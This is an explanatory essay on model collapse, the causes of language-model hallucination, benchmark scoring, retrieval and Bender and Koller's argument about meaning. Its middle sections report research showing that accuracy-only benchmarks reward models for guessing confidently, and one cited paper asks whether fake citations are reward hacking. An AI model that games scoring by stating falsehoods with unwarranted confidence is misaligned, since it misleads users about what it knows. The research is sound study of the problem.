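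Quantities such as height lose variety too. If we draw 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the values and their own mean. On average it is 99/100 of the original variance, because the sample's mean fits those values better than the true mean does. If we draw 100 new values from the fitted curve and fit again, the expected variance shrinks by another factor of 0.99. After 100 rounds it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. With 10,000 values per round, it would still be about 99%.

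Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Even so, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in such a chain of models shrinks to zero with probability 1, because random errors multiply. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most chains, while a few chains with huge variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends studying a single chain, since no developer can afford to train many chains of large models and average them.

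Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Then they had it continue every 64-token passage of those articles with another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on these continuations alone. Later generations increasingly wrote text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original text was kept in each round.

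The study's design made collapse more likely than it would be on the web. Each generation's text replaced the last one's, and the software searched for highly probable continuations, which reduces variety even without retraining. The damage was also limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

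### What changes when the old text stays

Old text stays on the web when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old text with adding to it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, used them to generate an equally large set of new stories, and trained a fresh model for the next round. Prediction error rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories.

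They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples with random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected squared error is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). With replacement, every round adds that amount again, so the error after *n* rounds is *n* times as large. With accumulation, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data, and its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

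| Rounds | Error when text is replaced | Error when text accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows forever | At most 1.64 |

This answers the prediction that models will become useless, but it doesn't rule out a loss of variety. In the same paper, models that generated pictures of faces got slightly worse even with accumulation. They still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, which may therefore have had fewer oddities to lose than human writing.

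*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its mathematical model, collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because the researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, so a permanent increase of 64% would not count. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse, some of them contradictory, in 28 papers.

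Schaeffer, who also worked on the 2024 reply, and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, since companies keep old text and improve their filters. They do expect rare content to disappear, though they can't say how much or how fast. They also calculated that if each round of data replaced the last, the number of rounds before total collapse would be proportional to the amount of data multiplied by a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models this way before noticing the onset of total collapse.

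Later work has mostly examined how much human text is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that it takes more than earlier research implied. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. This strict standard is useful to developers because an error that has stopped growing may still be serious. In practice, developers work under conditions between those of the two experiments. Old crawls remain available, but each training run uses only a selection of them, and no one has yet proved that error stays bounded under those conditions.

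### Languages with little text

Some languages have only a few thousand web pages, so a total of a quadrillion tokens across the web is little help to their speakers. In May 2026, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argued in *Position* that model collapse will affect these communities first. Their languages are already rare in training text, and automated text can easily outnumber a small body of human writing. Al Ghussin and colleagues could attribute only 546 documents to Malawi's Chichewa, so adding one automated site with 546 pages would make half of that collection automated. Collecting more human text would help, but these communities often lack the money for it. In one theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much real data, or a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic.

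Their argument is stronger than their evidence. They measured how well GPT-2, a mainly English model, predicted text in several languages, then added sentences it had generated. Swedish and Polish were affected worst, although both have far more text online than Albanian, which was also tested. The researchers call the result preliminary, and their paper gives two different numbers for the sentences they added. Visokay and colleagues' estimates don't yet support the prediction either, since pages without English contain less machine text than English pages. But the estimate for pages without English combines German and Japanese with languages such as Chichewa, and detectors perform worst there.

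Jarvis and colleagues also foresee a dilemma for speakers of small languages. They may publish machine-written text to keep their language's share of the web from shrinking further, but this would degrade the text that the next model learns the language from.

### Synthetic text that developers write on purpose

Developers also generate training text themselves. They know where it came from, can choose its style and subject, and can check it before use, none of which is possible with machine-generated text that a crawler picks up.

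In one of the largest tests, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the training text came from a language model, which either rephrased web pages, in an encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters on subjects taken from the web. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone did not bring this speedup. Models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse than those trained on web text, although mixing in one third textbook chapters helped after about 20 billion tokens.

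The comparison somewhat favors the synthetic text, because the ordinary pages were unfiltered and a good filter might have achieved part of the gain. The experiment also covered only one generation of synthetic text. Still, the result is consistent with research on collapse, because machine text helped most when plenty of human writing remained in the mixture. Generating models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text than models of that size, so the benefit did not simply come from copying a stronger model.

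Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known practical case of training partly on synthetic textbooks. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi's developers credit this text with better reasoning but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

Checking matters most in post-training, where developers already use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for written examples. In this method, developers generate many candidate questions, select those that target the current model's weaknesses, and have a strong, verified system answer them. They keep all earlier checked examples and start each round from the same base model, so one model's errors do not pass directly into the next model's parameters.

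Some faults are harder to check for, such as benchmark questions in the training text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested whether rephrasing had introduced them. In the worst case, 5,991 of 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, shared a sequence of ten tokens with a benchmark. The true figure may be higher, since such searches miss reworded questions.

Translation can supply text in languages that have little of their own, as in the MultiSynt/MT corpus. A model trained on such a corpus may learn to write fluently in a small language, but the subjects and opinions in its training text still come from the original writers.

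## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Inaccurate pages cause some of a model's errors, but a model would still make false statements even if every page in its corpus were accurate. Bender gave a sweeping explanation in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. According to one of her slides, when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she compared using a chatbot to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers questions with one of twenty stock phrases at random.

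This could mean that chatbots are no more accurate than random guessing, or that nothing in a model's training ties its output to the truth, so even its correct answers are due to luck.

It is false as a claim about accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are open-ended, so random guessing would score close to zero. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

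Pretraining does not directly reward truth, because the text carries no "true" or "false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes. But people mostly write the truth about well-known subjects. After "The capital of Australia is", a corpus will have "Canberra" far more often than "Sydney", so a model that predicts the text well will also get the fact right. A model is more likely to be right about a subject when many people have written about it accurately, and less likely when few have or when many have repeated a mistake. In post-training, developers can also reward correct answers directly when they can check them.

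### From writing statements to judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why models produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In their opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

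Their argument starts from a task that is easier than writing, which is judging whether a finished statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Let *E* be the number of plausible false statements and *V* the number of valid ones. We count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as rejecting it otherwise. If the model misjudges a share *m* of the test, then the probability that its own output is false is at least

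2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model fits the text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof deals separately with false statements that the model accepts and true ones that it rejects. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's false output as to its mistakes on the test. Suppose the true statements the model rejects make up a share *b* of the training text, and so *b*/2 of the test. If the model fits the text well, statements it rejects also make up about a share *b* of its output. The true ones among them have a probability of at most 1/*E* each, or *V*/*E*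 in total, so the rest of that output must be false.

For example, if the corpus contains no clue to a man's birthday, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half of the test wrong. With *m* = 0.5, *V* = 1, *E* = 364 and δ = 0, the formula gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. To two decimal places, this matches the error rate of guessing a date at random, which is 364/365. For facts that the model can recognise, *m* is near zero, and the formula is consistent with the model making no errors.

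The proof assumes a training text with no false statements. Real corpora contain many, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. Cleaning a corpus can remove errors that a model would copy, but it can't stop the model from making up an answer when the corpus lacks the fact. The poor data quality that critics complain about therefore explains only some of the falsehoods.

### Facts that appear once

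Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), began this line of work by linking hallucination to facts that appear only once in the corpus. The link comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose a birdwatcher has a list of 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. If we remove one bird at random, there is a 20% chance that its species no longer appears. The chance that the next bird the birdwatcher sees belongs to a new species is therefore also about 20%.

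The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of new birthday statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A pretrained model that fits the text well states birthdays for such people at roughly the same rate and has to make up the dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

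*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is now the smallest number of false answers to any question, and *N* is the number of examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 false dates and δ at zero, the minimum is 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand it is below zero and excludes nothing. They also describe an algorithm that fits the text well and has an error rate close to *s*, so for facts of this kind the minimum is not far from what a good method can achieve.

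Controlled simulations support the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. The extra weight made the model fit the original text less well, which increases δ and so lowers the minimum hallucination rate. This suggests that deduplication may increase hallucination. If five websites carry the same obituary and developers keep only one copy, a fact that appeared five times now appears once.

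Some errors need another explanation. Journals, libraries and authors' own web pages all list published articles, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive most of the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

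### Calibration before and after post-training

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because the training penalty is lowest when their probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model's probabilities for the answers A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper, Vempala goes further and argues that post-training destroys calibration.

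Even a calibrated model can sound certain. When it has no information about a person's birthday, it spreads its probability over 365 dates, but the software then picks one, and the reader doesn't see the probabilities. The text gives the date as plain fact, as an obituary or biography would, because that is how people write about birthdays.

A chatbot that replied "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would depart from its training text, because people seldom write about a birthday they don't know. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a chatbot that doesn't hallucinate to have a large δ, a measure of this departure. Departing from the text is not a fault in itself, but it is a problem when post-training makes chatbots overconfident, as it often does.

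Models contain usable information about what they don't know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and others in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to use this information in chatbots. They asked four models each of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice, and had each model judge whether its own two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the model declined to answer.

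| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Comparing GPT-5's answers across three runs cut its right answers by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30, which most users would consider a good trade. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores. The check works because a model that lacks a fact tends to give a different answer each time. It misses errors that the model repeats, and it takes three runs instead of one.

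### Why exams reward guessing

The same check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a high score on SimpleQA would leave it out. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average by answering and none by declining. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, earns a higher score on average than saying "I don't know".

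OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA illustrates the effect.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The model o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the model it was compared with, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" would get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

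"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2 and should decline.

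| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% sure | At 80% sure | At 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If each wrong answer lost 3 points, o4-mini's SimpleQA answers would score −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini's would score −56. A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both. The comparison is unfair, though, because nobody had told the models about a penalty. School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust.

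Current models adjust only partly to the stated threshold. The four models in the earlier table declined more questions as it rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the consistency check. They were therefore answering many questions they should have declined, which is direct evidence of overconfidence after post-training.

GPT-5-mini did better at choosing when to decline. In the *Nature* study's own run of SimpleQA, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. When told to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything, but only 21.8% of its answers were right. It got roughly one in ten of the additional questions right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had answered voluntarily, which shows that it had mostly declined questions it could not answer.

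### Objections to the theory

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2023 framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that standard, a true statement that the model inferred would be a hallucination. The later papers avoid this problem by letting *E* be any set of errors, including plausible falsehoods.

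The minimum error rate based on facts seen once also depends on the strong assumption that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. This suits birthdays, but most facts come with clues. A name can suggest a nationality, and the date of someone's first book limits their possible birth dates. A model that uses such clues could make fewer errors than the formula's minimum for arbitrary facts. The formula has the opposite problem with invented references, where it predicts few errors but models make many. Kalai and colleagues can attribute these errors to a poor model, but a theory that gives each kind of error a separate cause is hard to refute.

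There is less evidence for the post-training explanation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. An experiment could compare questions about real but obscure works with questions that have no answer, since a model lacks the knowledge in both cases. No one has shown that developers reject more cautious models because of their benchmark scores, either. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, which suggests that the pressure to score well is real but not decisive.

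Training on human ratings may be another cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which raters preferred replies that agreed with them, so this training could reward pleasing falsehoods. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its overall effect as still debated.

Others think the theory is too optimistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, whatever the scoring rule. Xu and others reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 proof that no language model can give the correct answer for every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that used a calculator and a list of known answers, and otherwise replied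 "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Both sides can be right, because Xu's definition of hallucination seems to count "I don't know" as a failure and Kalai's does not. Such a program would be useless for most purposes, though, so in practice it matters how many correct answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones.

### Retrieval and "papier-mâché"

Retrieval-augmented generation is the practice of adding search results to a chatbot's prompt. Bender dismissed it in the same lecture, arguing that papier-mâché made from good data is still papier-mâché.

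A model that is given a source still composes its answer token by token and can get the source wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports results from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which checks summaries of a supplied text for claims that the text does not support. In July 2026, such claims appeared in 7% of summaries by GPT 5.4, 5% by a model from Mistral and 3.3% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models made these errors even though the correct information was in the text they were given.

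But the material matters more than her comparison implies. A fact that appeared once in a corpus of trillions of tokens, or not at all, may be easy to find with a search, and the model then only has to repeat it. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which web retrieval combined with longer reasoning cut the hallucination rate to 8.6%. Instructing the model to flag uncertainty, with no other change, reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. Because the 8.6% rate reflects both retrieval and longer reasoning, it doesn't show the effect of retrieval alone. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination, but they warn that it won't help with tasks such as counting letters. Ordinary scoring also still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

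Retrieval also gives readers a source to check, though the source may be wrong too. According to Voss, the three worst chatbots in the First Page Sage study got their citations wrong more often than their answers. Bender argues in her slides that checking a chatbot properly takes longer than finding the information another way. That probably depends on the question, because opening one linked page takes seconds, but confirming every claim in a long summary can take an hour.

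Bender adds that a search chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because people would stop checking it. If they caught none of its 5 wrong answers in 100, they would have to catch more than 45 of the less accurate chatbot's 50 for it to mislead them less often. They might check everything it said or give up on it, and they would also use the more accurate chatbot more. Her slides give no measurements of either effect. She would object even to a chatbot that was always right, because an immediate answer takes away the chance to learn by refining a question and comparing sources, a loss that hallucination tests don't measure.

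### Hallucination scores in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. Of the questions it does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the percentage it answers wrongly instead of declining. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining does not change the score. This is the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, with *t* set to 0.5.

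The published figures are enough to calculate the others. The first row below comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* as it stood in April 2026, and the other two from the revised test at the start of November.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
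| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model in November, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. When Carbon answered, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable. The better choice depends on how much errors matter. Fable leads 68 to 59 if there is no penalty for errors, but if each error loses 3 points, Fable scores 2 and Carbon about 45.

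The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1%, but it is a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. Fable's 69% also sounds worse than it is, because it is a share of only the questions Fable did not get right, which were a third of the total.

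Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. The 54 in November came after the company made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the secret ones.

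Companies' own tests also show improvement. Blake reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at a setting that limits how long it reasons, reduced the factual error rate on internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7% of responses. Developers often choose difficult prompts for such tests, so the error rate in ordinary conversations may be lower.

Bigger models don't consistently hallucinate more or less than smaller ones. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) argues that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer. It cites June hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many. But small models differ just as widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented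 species of microbe and could reply "NA" if they did not know one. About a third of the replies described a microbe that does not exist. The best model, GPT-5-nano, did this for 0.5% of the names, and the worst, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for 92%. Both are among the smallest models their makers offer, so the difference probably comes from how the companies trained them.

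## Whether a model trained only on text can understand it

The critics' fourth claim is that a model built only from strings of words has no access to their meaning. This claim would apply even to a chatbot that never stated a falsehood, because someone can repeat a true sentence without understanding it. The claim grew out of a long dispute on Twitter in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to a blog post and a response. Bender and Koller (2020) then stated it precisely in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

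### The argument of 2020

Bender and Koller use the word "form" for anything observable in language, such as ink on a page or the sounds of speech. A speaker's purpose in producing form, such as passing on a fact or making a request, is their communicative intent. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* between the set *E* of expressions and the set *I* of intents, containing every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. For example, "It's cold in here" might be paired with the wish that someone close the window. They define understanding as working out *i* from *e*.

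Dictionaries and grammars describe conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. It often doesn't fully convey what the speaker intends. To understand "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon", a listener has to think of a man with one hand inside his coat and guess that the speaker means this pose. Conventional meaning also involves things outside language, because it must be possible to check a sentence against some state of the world.

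With these definitions, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out that relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. This definition includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not a chatbot after post-training.

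Bender and Koller defend the claim that form contains too little information with several examples. Nobody can learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. A model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, should be unable to run one, because it was never shown a program together with its results. A model trained on a pile of text and a separate pile of photographs should be unable to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that such tests seem unfair, but they think the unfairness supports their case because it comes from what the training data lack.

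They also cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not from recordings. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone who was paying attention to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't rule out that a system could learn another way by processing trillions of words, which no child has done.

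### The octopus, the bear and GPT-2

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

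The octopus may manage small talk, because those messages mainly have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about similar things, and A may well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful reply, because it cannot connect A's words to actual sticks or bears.

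Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear problem. It answered a plain cry for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" When they put the same plea in a story where a survival expert answers, the expert's suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

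That prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented their paper. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which at that time had learned only by predicting text. After some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found 17, so memorization can't explain the result. Later text-only models also did well on harder tests. Bender and Koller had praised DROP as a stricter test of understanding. It requires a model to combine facts from a paragraph and often to calculate with them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 79.7 out of 100 on DROP before any post-training.

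Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, such as backing away slowly. This is weaker evidence against the argument than the sums are, because the octopus saw only two people's messages, while a web corpus contains a great deal of advice from people who have met bears. Good advice shows that text can carry useful information about bears, which Bender and Koller can accept.

Arithmetic is harder for Bender and Koller to explain, because they described it as an external world that language has to connect with. They also argued that without learning meaning, an octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. A model that correctly adds numbers its training text never paired is not relying on memorised replies. Bender and Koller could answer that it has learned only a useful reflection of arithmetic in text, and their paper allows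 for such reflections. But if a reflection can produce correct answers to new problems, their argument no longer predicts which tasks a model will fail.

### Replies from philosophy

Many readers object that if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a model that receives nothing from outside it lacks meaning by definition. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They say they chose the most general definition they could, and that calling some deep grammatical structure "meaning" would ignore what people use language for.

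The objection is only partly right. The definition specifies what a model would have to learn, but not whether text contains enough clues to learn it. A detective who never saw a crime can often reconstruct it from traces. Bender and Koller need to show that text doesn't contain enough clues, which doesn't follow from a definition.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition itself. They argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. Someone who knows how "prime number" relates to division, factors and counting understands the term, although nobody has ever pointed at one. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning though no such machine exists. Text is full of relations between concepts, so a model might learn this kind of meaning from it. If this view is right, Bender and Koller can't settle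 whether a model has meanings by describing its training data, and researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

However, a network of relations between words may fit the world in more than one way. If every sentence about left and right in a corpus stayed true when the two words were swapped, a model could learn that they are opposites, but not which is which. Real text has few such symmetries, because a swap would make some sentences false, such as "most people write with their right hand". Sentences like this rule out some interpretations, but the model still needs some connection to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that base meaning on the roles of words require one. Part of the role of "cat", for example, is that people say it when they see a cat.

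A second group of philosophers accepts that words must refer to things but denies that every speaker needs direct contact with those things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having perceived either, because they belong to a community with a history of using those names. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. However, it is unclear what counts as belonging to the community. A person who has only heard of Peano can usually see, touch and ask about many other things, while a text-only model would have to inherit all of its references.

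Bender and Koller discuss two cases that help their opponents, one of which is machine translation. In 2018, researchers built translation programs from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. Bender and Koller admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, their conclusion would seem to be contradicted. They would then say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply is consistent, but it rules out another ability that people might have taken as a sign of understanding.

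The other case is the Java code on GitHub, which includes unit tests, short programs that specify what another program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This condition seems too strict, because a model has to predict the expected result in each test, and will do so better if it can work out what the program does. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as a recipe followed by cooks' reports of how the dish turned out.

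### Bender's answer

Bender has since put more weight on what people do with text than on what a corpus contains. In her 2026 slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she writes that "the meaning is not in the text". Knowing grammar and vocabulary gives a listener only the conventional meaning. In one of her examples, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." B has committed only to the statement that it is raining, and A has inferred the rest from the situation. On this account, communication is a joint activity in which people convey their intents and work out each other's.

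This argument is stronger against treating chatbots as speakers than against treating them as listeners. A chatbot may have no intent of its own to communicate, but the 2020 definition describes understanding as working out someone else's intent, which doesn't require having one. A program that reliably interpreted "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window would meet at least part of that definition.

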